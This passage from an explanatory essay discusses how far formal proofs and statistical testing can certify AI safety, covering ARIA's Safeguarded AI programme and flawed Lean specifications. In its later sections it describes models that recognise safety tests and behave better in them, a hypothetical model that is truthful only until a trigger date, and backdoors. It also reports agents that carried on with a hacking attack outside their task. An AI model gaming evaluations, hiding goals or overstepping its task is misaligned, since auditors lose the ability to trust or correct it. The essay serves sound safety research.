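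They also suggest writing specifications for whole systems instead of their parts. Nobody has a formula for when a picture shows a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is easier to define. The difficulty then moves into the world model, which has to describe how the camera's pictures relate to the people on the road.

### What a proof can cover in the physical world

Critics of the programme argue that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to show that part of its landing computer had no design errors. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even rule out a defective transistor in that computer. According to one analysis the critics cite, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

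Biology is harder to model than a spacecraft. To prove that a DNA-making machine never produces anything harmful, someone would have to predict what an unfamiliar virus does to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The critics add that a proof about a machine's design is useful to a buyer only if the buyer's machine matches that design. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which model they are using.

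Defenders reply, as others do to Rice's theorem, that we can design systems to be provably safe. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires no model of the human body. This guarantee is worth having, but it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to prevent this. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while an auditor has to rule out every harmful plan. An AI system's own predictive model may also be impossible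 for people to inspect.

The two sides agree more about software. A programmer can prove that a program does what its specification requires for every input. Proving that the program never harms anything else is much harder, because the specification would have to describe every way other systems can fail. For instance, the program might send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's database.

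Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk defending the approach, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned the network into a Python program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. This shows that a proof can cover far more than the training examples, though harmful advice lacks the exact definition that addition has.

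### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it proposes.

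The programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA announced that it would no longer fund a team to develop specialised AI for the project, because ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. It moved the £18 million set aside for that team into software tools. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has replaced Dalrymple as director. In the new programme thesis of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

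ARIA attributes these changes mainly to the speed of AI progress rather than to the critics' arguments. Still, the programme now concentrates on the kind of task for which the critics thought verification worked best. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as the first demonstration, and engineers know how to specify much of what a firewall should do. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases.

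### Whether a formal statement means what its author meant

A specification can be precise and still be wrong. Suppose a developer wants to prove in Lean that an agent never spends more than its budget, and writes this as "budget minus spending is at least 0". In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is therefore true however much the agent spends, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

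*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a proof checker used by several Lean projects confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is faithful to its source. Some projects review the statements separately. In one, two people other than the author must approve each statement before anyone writes a proof. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, uses an AI system to assess whether the formal statement fairly represents the informal one, though its policy says this is not expert review. Auditors could review safety specifications in the same way.

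Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, studied what happens to the argument when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a false proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean check therefore showed that the statement was true, but not that the original proof was correct.

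Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one step, the written version bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version uses five and so proves a weaker result. They accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct.

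An auditor who needs only the final theorem can ignore such differences, because any valid proof establishes it. The differences matter if a developer's safety report relies on an intermediate claim that the checked version proves only in a weaker form, so the auditor should read the formal version of every claim the report uses.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, partly because whether an expression refers to anything may depend on an unsolved problem. For example, "the smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" refers to a number only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Like Rice's theorem, this result limits general methods, in this case methods for resolving ambiguities in all texts, so an auditor with one unclear specification can still ask its author to rewrite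 it.

### What a clean test record establishes

When no proof is available, the auditor has to rely on tests, and the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A bound of one in a million requires about three million trials without a failure.

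Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the calculation above, the 95% upper bound is three per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

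Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Großmann argues that rare failures add up when people use a system at large scale. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. Long tasks also make testing slow. If each trial takes an agent one hour, three million trials take about 340 years of running time, though the auditor can run many of them at once. A vague specification weakens the statistics too, because it makes failures harder to recognise. If the judge notices only half of them, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n.

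The trials must also resemble real use, which changes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. Hostile users are a bigger problem because they search for the inputs that cause failures. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion will almost never appear in a random sample, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. A random sample could miss the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues in the same way.

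### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about its failure rate in real use, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If the model recognises 90% of the tests, a bound of one in a million takes 30 million trials instead of three million. If it recognises all of them, a clean record gives no bound. The auditor usually does not know r, and the tests the model fails to recognise may not be typical of real use.

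AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of AI news, reports that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who further trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

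Auditors can make tests harder to distinguish from real use, for instance by using recorded user requests. This is more difficult for agents, because the auditor usually has to simulate the files, websites and people that the agent interacts with. A proof about the weights avoids the problem because it covers every input in the stated region, whether or not the model classifies it as a test.

### Truthful until a certain date

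In the Scientific American article that uses chess to argue against alignment, the philosopher Marcus Arvan also makes an argument about evidence. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date would give the same result under either rule. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Arvan concludes that no research can determine whether a model will misbehave until it is too late.

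This is the problem of induction, the question of how a finite number of observations can justify a conclusion about unobserved cases. Nelson Goodman published a similar puzzle in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions.

The problem is separate from undecidability, because an auditor with unlimited computing power who sees only past outputs still cannot tell the two rules apart. If the programs are simple, an auditor who can read their code may distinguish them immediately, because the second contains a date. The same problem arises for bridges and employees, and people still have good reasons to trust many of them. Some of these reasons come from knowing how a thing works, not just how it has behaved.

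A fixed model's weights and the software that runs it determine its response to every possible prompt, including one that gives a date in 2030. They therefore contain evidence that tests cannot provide, although extracting it may be impractical. Arvan thinks research into the inner workings of models has the same problem as testing, since it also covers only a small part of the situations a model might face. This objection is fair when researchers have checked an explanation on only a few examples, but it does not apply to a proof about every input in a region, such as those that verifiers have produced for small networks. The auditor still needs induction to judge whether the inputs in real use will fall within that region.

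Arvan also argues that a model with bad goals would have reason to hide them, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. This makes the second rule more than a logical possibility. How much this possibility should worry an auditor depends on how often training produces such models, which researchers have to determine by experiment.

### A theorem about testing

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, tries to prove that no polynomial-time verifier can be both sound and complete. Part of the argument uses results on the computational complexity of verifying networks and, for Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem, though Agarwal accepts that this theorem does not cover deployed language models. In the other part, which is statistical, Agarwal claims that even if P equals NP, a sound polynomial-time verifier must reject some aligned systems because it can test only finitely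 many inputs.

The paper illustrates this with a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Suppose the auditor tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give identical answers, so the auditor must certify both or reject both. A sound auditor must reject both, even though the system with the 0.04 threshold is aligned.

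The proof assumes that the auditor learns about the system only from its outputs, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. Such a verifier can read the threshold and compare it with 0.05. Even an auditor who can only run tests could try the input 0.05, which settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05.

For richer systems, the theorem does describe a limit on testing. Whatever prompts an auditor has tried, another model could give the same answers to all of them and print the signing key in response to one the auditor did not try. An auditor who can analyse the weights does not face this limit.

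Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give outputs of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. Interval bounds certified this for up to 49% of the square and gave no answer for larger parts. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the statistical theorem, but the interval method computes output ranges from the weights, without testing any inputs, and fails because those ranges are too loose. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so an exact verifier could settle the question for the whole square by solving at most 529 small linear programs.

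The paper's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. Agarwal asks anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of soundness, completeness and speed they have given up, and what the remaining guarantee does and does not cover.

### Several safe systems together

Finally, Großmann argues that even a system that meets an agreed specification may contribute to harm. For example, if a predictive policing program sends more police to one district, they observe more crime there, and the program then sends still more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Large numbers of AI agents might also overwhelm a public office with applications that are each acceptable.

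In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Still, judging each agent separately is not enough to judge the group. An auditor can write a specification for the group, but then needs a world model that covers how the agents affect one another and the people around them.

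Großmann cites many undecidability and hardness results, but these arguments about values and groups do not depend on them and would apply even if someone found a fast way to verify every network.

### What outside auditors are asked to conclude

In late 2026, outside auditors face much narrower questions than whether a system is aligned. Some of these questions concern past events. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and classified it as a "misalignment incident". According to Großmann, the agents recognised that the attack was not part of their intended task but carried on. To reach a verdict like this, auditors need records of what the agents did and an account of what they were supposed to do, but they don't need to predict what the agents would do on every possible input.

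Other questions concern a developer's claims about its tests. Agarwal examined four published claims from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. All four are about results on particular tests or comparisons with other models. An auditor can check such a claim by repeating the tests, but the claim does not guarantee how the model will respond to other prompts.

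Auditors need access to check even these claims. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence about an AI system without unrestricted access to its weights. One method they discussed was the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to show that an answer came from the model the auditor tested, while keeping the weights secret.

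*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, none of which is about a limit on what computers can decide. The first three are the definition of harms and acceptable risks, legal powers to access models, and independent verification of safety claims. Another is evidence of safety before release.
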